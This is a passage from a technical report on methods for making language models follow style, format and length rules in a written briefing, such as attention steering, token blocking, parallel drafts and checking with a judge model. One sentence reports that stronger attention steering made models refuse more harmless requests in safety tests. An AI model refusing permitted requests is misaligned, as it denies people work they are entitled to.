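| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, no reasoning | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

The scoring exaggerates the collapse, because a model that skips one question can have all its later answers marked wrong even when they are correct. Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to another question in the prompt. These results concern the order of steps, so they provide little evidence about style rules, which apply all at once. But they are a good reason to list the instructions for each section in the order the model will write the sections.

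### Requesting one section at a time

The office can turn most of its rules about the whole response into rules about a single section by asking for an outline first and then for one section per request. Each request repeats the rules and includes the text so far. Four sections of 275 to 325 words each total 1,100 to 1,300 words, and software can adjust the later targets if an early section runs long. Each section needs exactly one heading, which the outline can supply. The last request can quote the opening question and ask for a final sentence that answers it.

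The evidence that writing each section in a separate request improves adherence is indirect. Most models in LIFT-Bench followed section rules better than whole-response rules, but scope may not explain the whole gap, and the models wrote each document in a single response. Separate requests also take more computation, because the model has to process the earlier text again each time, and the model may introduce and conclude every section as if it were a complete text. Neutral sections can still add up to a slanted briefing, so the outline should state where each side's argument goes.

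### Steering attention towards the instruction

Venkateswaran and Contractor's own method, SpotLight, increases the attention a model pays to chosen parts of the prompt. At each step and in every attention head, it measures the share of attention that goes to the instructions. If the share is below a target, usually 10%, it adds

ln(target share / current share)

to the score of each instruction token. When the current share is 2%, this multiplies the tokens' weights by five, and after rescaling they receive about 9.3% of the attention. When the share is already 10% or more, nothing changes. Xiang's boost, by contrast, applies however much attention the prompt already receives.

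SpotLight improved the IFEval scores of all seven models tested. The share of responses that followed every rule rose from 42% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen2.5 72B. The paper reports an average improvement of 26%, but its results table implies about 18%, or roughly eight percentage points. Only the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, improved by 26%.

The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5 7B started with 47% of responses and 59% of rules correct, but Goldstein and colleagues measured 71% for the same model on the same benchmark. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task. If the rewriting made the prompts harder, some of the improvement may only offset that added difficulty.

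In five-turn conversations, SpotLight reduced the average drop in accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%. It kept accuracy higher than repeating the instructions did, and combining the two methods helped further. On ComplexBench, SpotLight helped most with rules about structure, including formats and punctuation. It helped somewhat with style and did not improve general helpfulness.

With SpotLight, generation took 3% to 33% longer, depending on the model and dataset. A very high target made the model's text incoherent, and in safety tests higher targets made models refuse more harmless requests. The responses in these tests were fairly short, so the results don't show whether SpotLight would keep a model from using dashes late in a briefing. It is also unlikely to solve the length problem by itself, because attending to the word limit doesn't give a model a count of the words it has written.

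### Blocking tokens

Before each token is sampled, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. If it blocks every token that contains an em dash, the output can't contain one.

Blocking a word or phrase that spans several tokens is harder than blocking a single token. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. When they blocked 8,000 patterns this way, the quality of Gemma 3 12B's writing fell to 28 out of 100.

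An alternative method lets the model finish writing a banned phrase, then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It removed all the banned patterns without lowering quality, but with long lists it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. Banning only one or two phrases should slow generation much less, since the software would rarely have to go back.

Blocking distorts a text because it leaves earlier choices uncorrected, as in the example with headings and sentences. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a sentence with opening A or opening B, and then uses a dash 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B.

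| Opening | Model's own choice | Chance of no dash | Exact share under the ban | Share if software blocks dashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Of the sentences the model would naturally write without a dash, only a tenth (0.05 out of 0.50) start with A. When the dash is blocked, half of all sentences start with A and then have to continue in a way the model would rarely produce.

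Blocking can also make a model break other rules. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1 and complied about 90% of the time. When the output was restricted to 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the software forced the model to write 00000 whenever it started with 0.

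Blocking tokens can't guarantee a neutral tone, because a text can be slanted by what it leaves out. Software could make the last sentence start with "Yes" or "No", but this wouldn't ensure that the answer was right. Software can enforce the counting rules by blocking a fifth heading and withholding the end-of-text token until word 1,100, much as GLoBo controls section lengths. The model may then pad the text to reach that length.

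Grammar-aligned decoding aims to restore the exact shares by weighting each token by the chance that the model will then keep the rule (0.1 for opening A and 0.9 for opening B). Park and colleagues estimate these chances from earlier samples. After one sentence that starts with A, their method has recorded that the software blocked 90% of the probability after A, so it lowers A's share to about 9%, close to the correct 10%.

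A 1,600-token briefing has many possible beginnings, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the method of Park and colleagues can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small separate model to estimate the correction in advance, which leaves the language model unchanged. Generation takes at most 25% longer than with plain blocking, while Park's method can be 20 times slower. But the small model relies on a formal grammar, such as a database language has, and most style rules for prose can't draw on one.

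**Running several drafts in parallel.** Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed writing several drafts at once and dropping the unpromising ones along the way. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, the software repeats three steps:

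1. Extend each draft by a token or a longer unit, such as a line of code, while blocking forbidden tokens.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, and adjust it for the results of any slower checks.
3. When the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of drafts in proportion to them, so that some drafts continue in several copies and others disappear.

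Suppose five of ten drafts start with opening A and five with opening B. At the point where a dash might come, each A draft has a weight of 0.1 and each B draft has a weight of 0.9. After the redraw, one draft in ten starts with A on average, which is the correct share.

With ten drafts, accuracy on database queries rose from 53% without constraints to 56% with blocking and 62% with the full method. On writing formal descriptions of a planning goal, the figures were 6%, 9% and 42%. The slower checks, such as running unfinished code, contributed more than the correction for distortion. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but ten drafts also require the model to write about ten times as much.

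For the briefing, a judge model could check each paragraph for loaded language and lower the weight of drafts that contain any. Loula and colleagues mention criticism from another model as a possible check, but all four of their tasks used formal notation or code, so it's unclear how well this would work for prose.

### Drafting, checking and revising

An office that can't change how the model generates text can ask for several drafts and keep one that passes. If each draft passes with probability p, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of n passes is

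1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that avoids dashes in 99% of sentences writes a briefing with no dashes about 55% of the time. With three drafts, the chance that at least one has no dashes is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. With six drafts, it is above 99%.

The model writes much less text if it redrafts one section at a time. The table shows how much it has to write on average to get a clean briefing, assuming that lapses are independent and each of the four sections has 15 sentences.

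| Sentences without a dash | Redrafting the whole briefing | Redrafting only the sections that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8 briefings | 1.2 briefings |
| 93% | 78 briefings | 3 briefings |

The rate in the second row is close to GPT-4.1's rate under the ban in Freeburg's essays. At that rate, it is practical to regenerate each section until it is clean, but regenerating the whole briefing until it is clean would take too many attempts.

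**When the check is unreliable.** A text search for dashes makes almost no mistakes, but a judge of tone does. Suppose 55% of drafts are neutral, and the judge passes all of those and half of the slanted ones. If the office keeps the first draft that passes, the chance that it is neutral is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 · 0.5) ≈ 0.71

With a limit of three drafts, the office gets a neutral briefing about 70% of the time, compared with 91% if the judge were perfect. Allowing more drafts can't raise the figure above 71%, because the search also ends when the judge accepts a slanted draft.

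Extra drafts help less when failures are correlated, which may happen if some topics are harder than others. Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on half of the topics and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average is 55%, but at least one of three drafts passes only 74% of the time, because all three fail about half the time on the harder topics. If the topic entirely determines the result, extra drafts don't help. Changing the request or the model between drafts may help, though in ComplexIF every model failed on 36% of the tasks.

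A user can tell the model what was wrong with its response and ask for a revision. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) found that programs met more of their requirements when a model repeatedly revised them using a list of the requirements they had missed. But *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) warns that rewriting a complete response often breaks rules that the original followed. Its method checks each rule separately and changes only the parts that failed.

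Elder and colleagues apply the same principle in their repair prompt. They list the broken rules and tell the model to make only the necessary changes, without breaking any rule that the response already follows. The office shouldn't rely on that last instruction alone. If a revision fixes the broken rule 90% of the time but has a 5% chance of breaking each of the other four, only 73% of revisions will follow all five rules (0.9 · 0.95⁴). The office should rerun every check after each revision and keep the earlier version in case the new one is worse.

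**Reasoning first.** A reasoning model can plan and check part of its work before it answers, which is probably one reason reasoning helped in ComplexIF. In RIFT, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 also did better than the others, but even they rarely managed the jumps. In McMillan's sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 included the comment in 82% of functions, compared with 55% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 ran with reasoning on by default, but it also used a newer version of Claude Code, so the cause is unclear. A model can't find a dash in sentence 41 before it answers unless it writes out the full briefing in its reasoning, so the finished text still needs a check.

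### Remedies for the five rules

| Rule | Before writing | Check | If the briefing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | Name the dash and its substitutes, repeat the ban for each section, and block the tokens if possible | Text search | Replace the dash or rewrite that sentence |
| Four headings | Put the four headings in the outline | Program count | Merge, split or rename sections |
| Length | Set a range of 275 to 325 words per section | Program count | Ask for a cut or addition of a stated size in one section |
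| Ending | Settle the answer in the outline before writing the question | Judge that receives the first sentence and final paragraph | Rewrite the last sentence |
| Tone | Define plain and neutral, and give each side a place in the outline | Judge with the source material, plus a person for a sample | Rewrite the loaded sentence or add the missing argument |

The office should order these repairs so that later ones don't undo earlier ones. Adding a missing argument changes the length, and any rewriting can introduce a dash, so it makes sense to correct the tone first, then the headings, length and ending, and the dashes last. Even replacing a dash can change the word count, because a program that splits text at spaces counts two words joined by an unspaced dash as one. A briefing of exactly 1,300 words could go over the limit when the office replaces its last dash with a comma and a space.
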